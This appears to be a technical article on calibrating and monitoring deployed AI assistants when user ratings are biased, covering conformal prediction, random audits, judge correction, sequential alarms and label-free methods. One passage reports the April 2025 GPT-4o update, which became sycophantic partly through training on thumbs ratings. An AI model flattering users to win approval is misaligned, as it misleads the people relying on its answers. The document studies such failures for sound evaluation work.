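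**Effect on adaptive conformal inference.** If ACI updates only when a label arrives, it brings the error rate among labelled rounds to the target. At a target of 10%, the odds of a miss in those rounds are 1 to 9. The true odds across all rounds are 1/9 times the rate at which customers rate hits, divided by the rate at which they rate misses. The table assumes that the ratio of these two rates stays constant and that customers report hits and misses truthfully.

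| Reporting rate for misses, relative to hits | True miss rate | Misses in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as high | 2.2% | 217 |
| Twice as high | 5.3% | 526 |
| Equal | 10.0% | 1,000 |
| Half as high | 18.2% | 1,818 |
| One fifth as high | 35.7% | 3,571 |

If customers mainly report misses, the sets become larger than necessary. If they mainly report successes, perhaps because most people who don't find their answer leave, more than a third of the sets miss the correct answer. ACI's guarantee holds in every row, but only for the labelled rounds, where the miss rate is always 10%.

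### Who rates, and why

Evidence on r1 and r0 is scarce because measuring them requires knowing which unrated answers were right, but studies of deployed systems show that raters are a small and unrepresentative minority. Nam and colleagues followed 372 users of Google's coding assistant for nine weeks. The ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so at least about 250 users never rated anything.

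*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that people who click thumbs up or down are a self-selected group. They may be more likely to rate notably helpful or notably problematic conversations, which would over-represent both kinds. If the ratings come from both extremes, they could still give roughly the right average while providing little information about ordinary answers.

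Liu and colleagues found that comments written during conversations are mostly complaints. Nam and colleagues saw the same tendency and suggest it arises because a user often has to ask for a correction to get a better answer, but gains nothing by praising a good one. For a support assistant, this would make r0 larger than r1.

The rates also depend on how easy it is to respond in the interface. *Feedback by Design* (2026) studied four barriers that keep users from giving feedback and tested FeedbackGPT, a chat system designed to lower them. Redesigning the rating buttons may change r1 and r0 by different amounts. The observed accuracy would then change even if the assistant's answers stayed the same, and an online calibrator would treat that change as drift.

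The ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how relying on approval ratings can contribute to flattery. OpenAI believes that adding thumbs ratings to the training, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, the model did well in tests on a small number of users, with metrics that included thumbs ratings. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

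Several changes happened at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, but it illustrates the danger of using one kind of feedback both to adjust a system and to test it. The support operator could fit a calibrator to customer ratings and then measure its ECE on the next day's ratings. With rating rates of 2% and 10%, a calibrator that assigned 0.64 confidence to answers in the top bin would appear perfectly calibrated in that test.

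Recalibration could raise the confidence assigned to flattering answers. If customers approve of wrong answers that agree with them, the calibrator will learn to treat agreeable answers as reliable. Recalibration doesn't change the answers themselves, so it can't make an assistant more flattering.

### When the labels are wrong

A thumbs-up on a wrong answer is a false label, which is a different problem from a missing label. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies adaptive thresholds when feedback arrives after every round but sometimes falsely reports a hit as a miss or vice versa.

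Let f be the share of hits that customers report as misses, and g the share of misses that they report as hits. With a true miss rate e, the reported rate is f(1 − e) + (1 − g)e. The update steers this to the target α, so

e = (α − f) / (1 − f − g)

With α = 0.1, different error patterns lead to very different results:

| Hits reported as misses (f) | Misses reported as hits (g) | True miss rate |
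|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 11.1% |

Random reporting mistakes make the sets too large, even when customers are equally likely to misreport a hit or a miss. When nine out of ten sets contain the correct reply, a 5% chance of a false report produces nine times as many false misses as false hits. Once that chance reaches 10%, false misses alone reach the target miss rate, and the system responds by putting every reply in every set. If customers overlook half of all misses but also report about 5% of good sets as misses, the two errors nearly cancel and the miss rate stays close to its target.

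Wang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't assume fixed rates. If F is the number of hits reported as misses and G the number of misses reported as hits, the gap between the average miss rate and the target is at most

usual start-up term + |F − G| / T + max{αG, (1 − α)F} / T

The middle term is the imbalance between the two kinds of false report. In the last row of the table, false hits outnumber false misses by 1.1% of rounds, and the miss rate is 1.1 percentage points above the target. The final term arises because the telescoping proof works only if the cut-off moves back once it admits every reply, but a false report of a miss pushes it further out.

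The first remedy is a filter that ignores impossible reports. The system records a hit if the set contained every reply and a miss if the set was empty, whatever the customer said. This removes the final term of the bound, but the system still accepts false reports about all other sets.

The second remedy, active compensation, also corrects for the known frequency of false reports. If one report in five is false at random, the system counts each reported miss as 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 misses and each reported hit as −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. On average, a true miss then counts as 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and a true hit as 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, so the average update is the same as with truthful reports.

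To estimate how often reports are false, the system shows some complete sets and some empty ones, for which the correct reports are known in advance. Wang and colleagues did this in the first 50 rounds, showing 45 complete sets and 5 empty ones, so the average miss rate in these rounds also matched their 10% target.

In an image classification test with 100 classes and 10,000 rounds, ordinary updates produced larger prediction sets as the share of false reports grew, until the sets included almost every class. The filter reduced this growth, and active compensation kept coverage close to 90% at every error rate tested.

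In another test, on predicting how people rate photographs, half of the reports were false, and true and false reports each came in long runs. The system checked at intervals whether reports were currently true or false, and assumed the result held until the next check. This worked as long as the checks were frequent compared with the length of the runs. Checking very often made the sets larger on average, because many were complete sets shown only as a check.

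These methods would need changes before a support operator could rely on them. For random errors, active compensation assumes that hits and misses are equally likely to attract a false report. If customers have f = 5% and g = 50%, as in the last row of the table, the 50 test rounds would give an estimated overall error rate of about 9.5%. The compensated updates would then settle at a true miss rate of about 28%, compared with 11.1% without compensation. The operator could estimate f and g separately, but five empty sets are far too few to estimate g usefully. Also, an assistant that writes free text can't show a set containing every possible answer.

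When labels carry little information, even a perfect correction is very sensitive to small errors. At the objection rates that Huang found in ChatGPT conversations, f is 0.19 and g is 0.76, so the denominator in the formula is only 0.05. A reported miss rate of 20% corresponds to a true miss rate of 20%, but a reported rate of 21% corresponds to a true rate of 40%. An error of one percentage point in the estimate of f is enough to make the system useless.

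### Confidence that discourages checking

The examples so far use fixed rates of checking and rating. The displayed confidence may affect these rates, since customers have less reason to check an answer that the assistant presents as 95% certain. None of the rating data above compares users who saw a confidence score with users who didn't, so the rates in the next two examples are assumptions.

Suppose customers check 10% of answers with a displayed confidence below 0.8 and 1% of those above it. The assistant gives 500 answers a day about a new product, and 75% of them are right. If it displays a confidence of 0.58 for these answers, customers produce 50 labels a day, and a histogram with a decay of 0.98 per label halves the error in about 16 hours. If it displays 0.92, the error is just as large, but customers produce only 5 labels a day, so halving it takes a week. Over-confidence therefore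 lasts ten times as long as under-confidence, even when the checks are truthful and unbiased.

The effect can be worse if confidence mainly affects how often customers notice errors. Suppose they rate 2% of right answers at any displayed confidence, but report 10% of wrong answers when it is below 0.8 and only 1% when it is above. If 80% of answers are right, the accuracy among rated answers is 44% below 0.8 and 89% above it. A calibrator that starts at 0.70 then settles at 0.44, and one that starts at 0.85 settles at 0.89, because each value matches the ratings collected at that confidence.

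If the true accuracy then falls to 70%, the accuracy estimated from ratings of high-confidence answers is still 82%. Because this is above 80%, customers remain inattentive. The displayed confidence drops by 7 points instead of 10 and is now 12 points too high.

In some systems, the review rule creates a similar loop that doesn't depend on customers' psychology. If staff review every answer with a confidence below 0.85, every answer in a group displayed at 0.84 gets a label. If a few lucky outcomes raise the group's score to 0.86, it leaves the review queue and only customer ratings remain. Losing staff labels when confidence is too high is more harmful than the abstention trap described earlier, which stops feedback when confidence is too low, because customers see the wrong answers.

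### Estimating quality from biased ratings

If the rating rates are unknown, an operator could try to estimate them together with answer quality. Morandi and Viswanathan attempt this with a Bayesian model that groups conversations by topic. For each topic, it estimates the share of good answers, how often users rate good answers, and how often they rate bad ones.

They tested it on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four model answers each and quality scores from GPT-4. They took 5,000 prompts, counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and grouped the prompts by meaning into 18 topics. They dropped the prompts that fitted no topic, about half of the total, which left 10,232 answers.

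The experiment used a simulator instead of real users. For each topic, the simulator set the chance that a good answer would be rated to between 2% and 12%, and multiplied it by a factor between 1 and 10 for bad answers. The simulated ratings were always accurate, so the experiment tests what happens when users rate some answers more often than others, but not when they misjudge answers. The simulator rated 16.7% of answers, a much larger share than users rated in Google's coding assistant.

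| Estimate | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True value, by GPT-4's scores | 62.5% |
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% |
| Ratings weighted by each topic's response rate | 37.9% |
| Bayesian, same rating rate for good and bad answers within a topic | 36.4% |
| Bayesian, one pair of rating rates for all topics | 84.7% |
| Bayesian, separate rates for each topic, vague priors | 30.0% |
| Bayesian, separate rates for each topic, informed priors | 54.8% |

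The plain average is off by 36 points. By the log-odds formula, users would produce an error this large if they rated bad answers 4.7 times as often as good ones. Inverse-probability weighting removes only the part of the bias that comes from some topics getting more ratings than others, because the weights are the same for good and bad answers on a topic.

Only the informed model came close to the true value, and it was the only Bayesian version whose 95% interval contained it, though that interval was wide (37.6% to 72.0%). In 50 further simulations with different rating rates, the model's interval always contained the true value, but its estimate was too low in 45 of them. When users rated good and bad answers at equal rates, the model was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5, because the model is built on the assumption that users rate bad answers more often.

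The informed model's priors match the simulator. The model starts by assuming that users rate about 7% of good answers and rate bad answers about 2.5 times as often. In the simulator, the rate for good answers was uniform between 2% and 12%, so its average was exactly 7%. The factor for bad answers had a median of about 3.2, well within the prior's likely range. Morandi and Viswanathan state that they calibrated the 7% on data representative of the simulator. The experiment therefore shows that the model works if operators already know roughly how often users rate good and bad answers, but it doesn't show that they know this.

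A dashboard counts ratings, but the model requires the rates at which customers rate right and wrong answers. The support assistant received 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, or 1.25 thumbs down for each thumbs up, although customers are five times as likely to rate a wrong answer as a right one. To convert the counts into rates, the operator has to know how many answers were right.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half of the answers are right. The assistant gets a thumbs-up on 1.6% of all answers, so the rate for right answers would be 3.2%. Dividing 1.6% by 3.2% then gives an accuracy of 50%, which is the initial assumption. They defend the assumption on the grounds that the priors are wide enough to allow for an accuracy between 30% and 70%. Wide priors help the interval more than the estimate, and the assistant's true accuracy of 80% lies outside that range.

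**Different assistants with the same ratings.** The underlying problem is that each topic provides two numbers, the shares of answers with a thumbs-up and with a thumbs-down, and the model has to find three. Here are four assistants that would all get a thumbs-up on 1.6% of their answers and a thumbs-down on 2.0%:

| Accuracy | Right answers rated | Wrong answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
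| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 40.0% |

Any accuracy from 1.6% to 98% fits these ratings for some pair of rates. More ratings would make the estimates of the two shares more precise but would not rule out any of the rows.

The default priors don't distinguish the rows either. In a simplified version of the model with a single topic, they give an estimate of about 54%, with a 95% interval from roughly 30% to 79%. The result is the same for every row because the data are the same. It is 10 points too high for the assistant that is right 44% of the time and 26 points too low for the one that is right 80% of the time, which is just above the interval.

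Comparing how well models fit the ratings doesn't help choose between them. In the UltraFeedback test, the informed model and the one that assumed equal rating rates within each topic predicted the ratings almost equally well, but one was wrong by 8 points and the other by 26. Morandi and Viswanathan note this and advise against choosing a model by its fit.

In the real deployment, the gap between the raw ratings (34%) and the corrected estimate (83%) is even larger. To account for the whole gap, users would have to have rated bad answers about 9.5 times as often as good ones. That is possible, but well above the range of 1.5 to 6 that Morandi and Viswanathan take from industry surveys. The deployment figures come from a technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. An outsider can't tell whether 34% or 83% is closer to the truth without labels for answers that users didn't choose to rate,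 such as labels from random audits.

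## Random checks and substitutes for user labels

An operator who picks answers at random for experts to check knows exactly how likely each answer was to get a label. That probability depends neither on whether the answer was right nor on how confident it sounded, so the bias of customer ratings can't arise. Suppose experts check 400 of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers and find 320 of them right. The estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

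√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. The same day's 360 customer ratings, almost as many labels, put accuracy at 44%. The precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of answers, so 400 checks would do equally well for an assistant with a million answers a day. At $3 a review, they cost $1,200.

A single audit is less informative about individual confidence bins. The three bins would get about 40, 80 and 280 checks, with standard errors of 7.7, 5.3 and 1.8 points. An operator who wants to recalibrate the low scores can check more of them, as long as the operator then weights each label by the inverse of its known probability of being checked.

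### Correcting customer ratings with an audit

A small audit can also make the much larger stream of ratings usable. On the day of the audit, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1 and the odds among ratings are 160/200 = 0.8. Because selective rating shifts the log-odds by a constant, the ratio of the two rating rates, r1/r0, must be 0.8/4 = 0.2. On later days, the operator can divide the odds among ratings by 0.2 without another audit:

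| Since the audit | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Corrected accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 160 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| The assistant has got worse | 150 | 250 | 75% | 75% |
| Customers rate 15% of wrong answers instead of 10% | 160 | 300 | 73% | 80% |
| Customers rate 5% of wrong answers | 160 | 100 | 89% | 80% |

One day's ratings track changes in accuracy slightly better than another 400 expert checks would. The ratings can't improve the estimate of the accuracy level, because any error in the audit carries over into the ratio and then into every later estimate.

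The last two rows show how the correction becomes inaccurate when a redesigned button or a new group of customers changes the rating rates. At an accuracy of 80%, a 13% change in the ratio moves the estimate by 2 percentage points, as much as the audit's standard error.

Some of these changes can be detected from the number of ratings. The audit implies that customers rate 2% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so 160 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down should come from 160/0.02 + 300/0.1 = 11,000 answers, but the assistant gave only 10,000. Because ratings fluctuate from day to day, it would take about a week of them to detect this discrepancy reliably. The check also misses changes that offset each other. If customers rated 1.75% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, the assistant would get 140 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, exactly as if its accuracy had fallen to 70% and the rating rates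 had stayed the same.

Only new expert labels can separate these two cases. If the operator spreads the checks out, at 57 a day or 400 a week, and re-estimates the ratio each week, comparing two weekly estimates can still miss a 40% change in the ratio, which is enough to move the corrected accuracy from 80% to 85%. It is safer to take accuracy from the latest audit and use the ratings to look for early signs of change between audits.

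The audit can also test whether one ratio fits all confidence levels. In the earlier example where customers report only 3% of the convincing wrong answers in the top bin, the overall ratio is about 0.27. Applying it to the top bin gives an accuracy of 96%, but the 280 checks in that bin would show an accuracy of about 90%, more than three standard errors lower.

### Automated judges and prediction-powered correction

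A second language model can judge all 10,000 answers every day. The judge in the ExAUL experiments agreed with human annotators 91.7% of the time. If all the disagreements went in one direction, measured accuracy would be off by 8.3 percentage points, however many answers the judge labelled.

Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels to remove this bias. Let f_i be the judge's label for answer i and y_i the expert's. With N judged answers, of which experts check n, the estimate is

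accuracy = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

The first sum runs over all answers and the second over the audited ones. Suppose the judge approves 87% of the 10,000 answers, and the 400 audited answers look like this:

| | Judge says right | Judge says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says right | 312 | 8 |
| Expert says wrong | 32 | 48 |

The judge wrongly approves 32 answers and wrongly rejects 8, so it overestimates accuracy by 24/400, or 6 points. The corrected accuracy is 87% − 6% = 81%. Its standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2 for the audit alone, which would need about 230 more expert checks to match it. The error is smaller because 90% of the terms in the second sum are zero.

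A poor judge makes the estimate worse. With 60 wrong approvals and 60 wrong rejections, the standard error would rise to 2.7 points. The usual remedy multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ y_i + λ · (judge's average over all answers − judge's average over audited answers)

With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The error is smallest when the weight is about 0.75 for the judge in the table and about 0.06 for the poor judge.

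If experts check some kinds of answers more often than others, each correction also needs a weight. With o_i = 1 for audited answers and q_i for the probability of an audit, the estimate becomes

accuracy = (1/N) Σ [ f_i + (o_i / q_i)(y_i − f_i) ]

Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the probabilities q_i or the judge's predictions for each kind of answer are right. In either case, the choice of which answers to label must not also depend on correctness. An operator therefore can't replace the experts with customer ratings to save money.

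The same correction works in adaptive conformal inference (ACI). Let j_t be 1 if the judge labels the prediction set as missing the correct reply, and 0 otherwise. The update then replaces err_t with j_t + (o_t / q_t)(err_t − j_t), which has the right average however biased the judge is. But with 4% of rounds audited, each disagreement found in an audit is multiplied by 25, so the judge has to be very accurate. At a miss rate of 10%, an update from audits alone has a mean square of 2.25. A judge that disagrees with the experts in 2% of rounds lowers that to 0.57, while one that disagrees in 10% raises it to 2.49. Agreement of 90% is no help here, since a judge that always reported a hit would agree with the experts just as often.

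### Alarms when errors pass a limit

An operator can also use audits to decide when to intervene, for instance by withdrawing a faulty release. Running an ordinary statistical test every day doesn't work well for this, because a 5% chance of a false alarm each day makes at least one almost certain over a hundred days.

Sequential tests let the operator check the result after every label. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 20%. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after every audited error and by 0.875 after every right answer. At an error rate of exactly 20%, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, and at lower error rates it is below 1. The operator raises the alarm if the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5% if the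 error rate stays within the limit.

If the error rate rises to 30%, the natural log of the wealth grows by an average of 0.028 per audited answer. The wealth then takes about 106 answers to reach 20, or about two days at 57 checks a day. A test with these multipliers would usually miss a rise to 22%, and even the best multipliers for that case (1.1 and 0.975) would take about 2,500 answers to detect it. An operator who doesn't know how large a breach to expect can split the initial wealth among several bets.

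During a long good period, the wealth sinks so low that it takes too long to recover after a failure. The operator can reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the 5% limit then no longer holds for the whole life of the system. With resets, an alarm level of 10,000 ensures at least 10,000 audited answers between false alarms on average, and a rise to 30% takes up to about 330 answers to detect. All of this assumes random checks, because a more prominent thumbs-down button could set off a test that used customer ratings.

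### Online conformal prediction with queries

In an audit, the customer receives the assistant's answer and an expert checks it afterwards. In some other systems, the check replaces the answer, for example when a question goes either to the assistant or to a member of staff. Skalse, Pona and colleagues study this case in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026). In each round, the system either shows a prediction set or obtains the correct label, but never both, so it cannot be checked whether the sets it showed contained the correct label.

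Their algorithm, OCPQ (online conformal prediction with queries), asks for the label with a fixed probability ε. Otherwise, it draws a threshold m from a list and shows every reply whose probability is within m of the highest. With m = 0 it shows only the most probable reply, and with m = 1 it shows all of them. A threshold earns a reward

R = 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the correct reply, and R = 0 if not

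where the operator chooses β between 0 and 1. A query earns nothing. With β = 0.9, a set that contains the correct reply earns 0.98 at m = 0.2 and 0.90 at m = 1.

A query reveals what every threshold would have earned in that round. The algorithm keeps a running total for each threshold and adds

- 1 in a round without a query
- 1 − (1 − R)/ε in a round with one

On average it adds (1 − ε) + ε − (1 − R) = R, so the total is an unbiased estimate of what the threshold would have earned if the system had used it every time. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting that never adds more than 1. The proof requires this bound. The algorithm draws each threshold with probability proportional to exp(η × total), where η is a learning rate.

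Suppose the thresholds are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the stream has 10,000 questions. The system queries staff about the earlier question with "refund" at 0.50 and "exchange" at 0.41, and a staff member replies that the customer needs an exchange. With the recommended settings, threshold 0 loses 5.8% of its weight because it would have shown only "refund". The weights of the other thresholds change by at most 0.3%. Rounds without a query raise all totals equally, so the probabilities don't change.

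**Query rate.** Skalse and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/3), which is 4.6% of 10,000 rounds and 1% of a million. The assistant would hand 464 questions to staff if the operator planned for one day, but only 100 a day if the operator planned for a hundred days. The regret has three parts:

ln(number of thresholds)/η + εT + (η/ε)T

The middle term is the reward lost to queries, and the last term comes from noise in the estimates, which grows when queries are rare. With ε = T^(−1/3) and a suitable η, all three terms are of order T^(2/3).

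**Coverage.** The threshold m = 1 always contains the correct reply and earns β every time, so the best threshold earns at least βT. The algorithm's own reward is at most the regret lower, and no round pays more than 1. The number of rounds in which it shows a set with the correct reply is therefore at least βT minus the regret. With |M| thresholds, this gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln |M|) + 1) / T^(1/3)

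Queries count as misses here. With six thresholds, the subtracted term is 0.17 for one day and 0.037 for a hundred days, so β = 0.9 guarantees 73% over one day and 86% over a hundred days. These figures are averages over the algorithm's random choices. If the operator wants 95% certainty for a single hundred-day run, the guarantee falls to about 78%.

The algorithm can also cover more than the operator needs. Suppose m = 0 covers 70% of questions, m = 0.4 covers 90% and m = 1 covers everything. With β = 0.9, their average rewards are 0.70, 0.864 and 0.90, so the algorithm moves towards showing every reply, although m = 0.4 would reach 90% coverage. The operator would have to set β below 0.84 for m = 0.4 to have the highest average reward. Skalse and colleagues saw this in image classification, where many values of β favoured one of the two extreme thresholds. Their adaptive version estimates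 its own coverage from the queried rounds and corrects β at intervals. If the target is 90% and the estimate is 95%, it sets β to 0.85. This brought coverage closer to the target in their experiments, but they have no proof that it converges there.

Querying difficult questions more often than others can weaken the regret bound. The noise in the bound depends on the sum of 1/q_t, where q_t is the probability of querying question t, and for a fixed number of queries this sum is smallest when all q_t are equal. With the assistant's 464 queries, asking about half of the questions at 8% and the other half at 1.3% would more than double the sum. This argument concerns only the upper bound, but Skalse and colleagues also show that no algorithm, whatever its querying rule, can guarantee regret of a lower order than T^(2/3) against the worst stream. Selective querying may still help on real streams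 with a pattern to exploit.

They tested OCPQ on a safety monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe and 13 risky categories. The underlying classifier had learned only from ordinary prompts. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 78.5% for ordinary prompts and 59.1% for deliberately evasive ones. On a stream of 6,404 evasive prompts, with β = 0.75 and queries in 5.4% of rounds, the results depended on the number of thresholds:

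| Thresholds | Coverage | Guaranteed coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 54% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 72.1% | 48% | 2.99 |

With 64 thresholds, about 76% of the sets shown contained the right category. The guaranteed coverage (calculated here from the formula above) was far below the observed coverage in both cases. ACI, which received every label, needed smaller sets for the same coverage, but Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small. In another test, a stream switched from 10,000 clean images to 20,000 corrupted ones. Coverage was affected but recovered quickly and stayed above the guarantee.

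Two of the assumptions may not suit a support operator. The first is that the stream is fixed in advance, but customers ask follow-up questions that depend on the last answer. The second is that each label arrives before the next question. If labels can be up to 100 questions late, the operator can run 100 interleaved copies of the algorithm, but this raises the regret bound by a factor of 4.6 and the hundred-day gap in coverage from 3.7 to 17 points.

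### SECL: learning from the model's own check

Some methods adapt to a shift without any new labels. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SECL. The confidence a model states along with an answer is often too high, but the probability it gives to "True" when asked afterwards whether the answer is true or false tends to be better calibrated. SECL trains the stated confidence towards this probability while the model is in use.

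1. A change detector follows the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. An accumulated rise above the running average triggers an alarm and starts a training burst of 50 questions.
2. For each of these questions, a frozen copy of the original model assesses the answer and several alternatives. Models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown, so SECL scores the answer relative to the alternatives.
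3. If the self-check and the stated confidence differ by more than one tenth-wide bin, SECL trains a small set of added weights, about 0.01–0.02% of the model's size. The target lies halfway towards the self-check, but never more than 0.075 from the stated confidence. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and a self-check of 0.30, the target is 0.825.

Unlike the other methods, SECL changes the model, although accuracy stayed within one point in the experiments. Hedna and colleagues gave four small models 2,000 questions in four blocks, one each on school mathematics, general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions. SECL trained on 6–26% of the questions. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

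| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, self-check | ECE, SECL | ECE, SECL with blocks reversed | AUROC, self-check | AUROC, SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

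SECL reduced the ECE of the stated confidence by 56–78% and also beat the self-check it learned from. When the blocks came in reverse order, the reduction was only 16–60%, and SECL no longer beat the self-check on any model. SECL's scores also separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, and on Phi they were hardly better than chance. An operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers would do better to use the self-check directly, though it takes about six passes through the model per question, compared with 1.8 to 4.6 for SECL.

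SECL depends on the quality of the signal it learns from. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with agreement among ten sampled answers, which was overconfident, the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 without training. On Qwen 2.5-3B, the self-check was worse than the stated confidence, and SECL brought no improvement. They needed labelled questions to detect these failures, so an operator needs some labels before relying on a label-free method.

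SECL can't detect an error that the self-check shares. Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and the assistant still says 30. If it states a confidence of 0.90 and the self-check also gives 0.90, SECL has nothing to correct. If the stated confidence is only 0.60, SECL will raise it. The change detector doesn't help either, because it monitors entropy instead of errors. It also responds only to rising entropy, so it would miss a shift towards questions that the model answers wrongly but with great certainty.

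### CoFact: reweighting old labels

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model unchanged. It filters the claims in each answer, as Rubashevskii and colleagues do, with a cut-off set from old answers whose claims were labelled. It aims for at most a share α of the filtered answers to contain a false claim. When the mix of questions changes, it gives more weight to the old answers that resemble current ones.

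Suppose the operator has 1,000 labelled answers, 800 about billing and 200 about technical problems. At the current cut-off, 5% of the filtered billing answers and 25% of the technical ones still contain a false claim, for an average of 9%. If the two topics become equally common, the average rises to 15%. CoFact would weight each billing answer by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each technical one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, then choose the cut-off from the weighted scores. The technical answers would then make up half of the total weight, so the cut-off would become stricter without anyone checking new answers.

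These weights are density ratios, which measure how much more common a kind of question and answer is now than in the calibration set. Real questions don't fall neatly into two groups, so CoFact estimates the ratios with a model that compares old and new inputs. It runs several copies of this model with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, much as SAOCP does, and combines them according to their past performance.

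Hu and colleagues tested it on medical answers and short biographies, aiming for 90% of answers to contain no false claims. They simulated four patterns of change over 2,000 rounds. The table gives the range of averages over the four patterns.

| Method | Medical: free of false claims | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: free of false claims | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
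| Cut-offs with guarantees for groups | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

Another test of CoFact used real prompts from the WildChat log in their original order, with the first half for calibration. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 rounds and came close to it after about 150, while the fixed cut-off stayed below the target.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream. Let V be the total amount by which the distribution of inputs moves. According to the theorem, the gap from α shrinks at least as fast as (V/T)^(2/3), apart from terms that depend on the length of the stream and the size of the calibration set. But the lemmas in the proof support only the slower rate (V/T)^(1/3). For V/T = 0.001, the slower rate gives 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires the density ratios to be bounded, so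 it doesn't cover questions about a new product with no counterpart among the old ones.

CoFact's main assumption is that a given answer to a given question is as likely to be true now as it was during calibration. The new refund period breaks this assumption because some replies that experts marked as true are now false. Customers still ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same replies, so the density ratios stay at 1 and the cut-off doesn't move. If 500 of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers state the old period, its error rate rises from 20% to 25%. A sequential test with a limit of 20% and well-chosen bets would need an audit of about 400 random answers to raise the alarm, and about 20 of those answers would state the old period.
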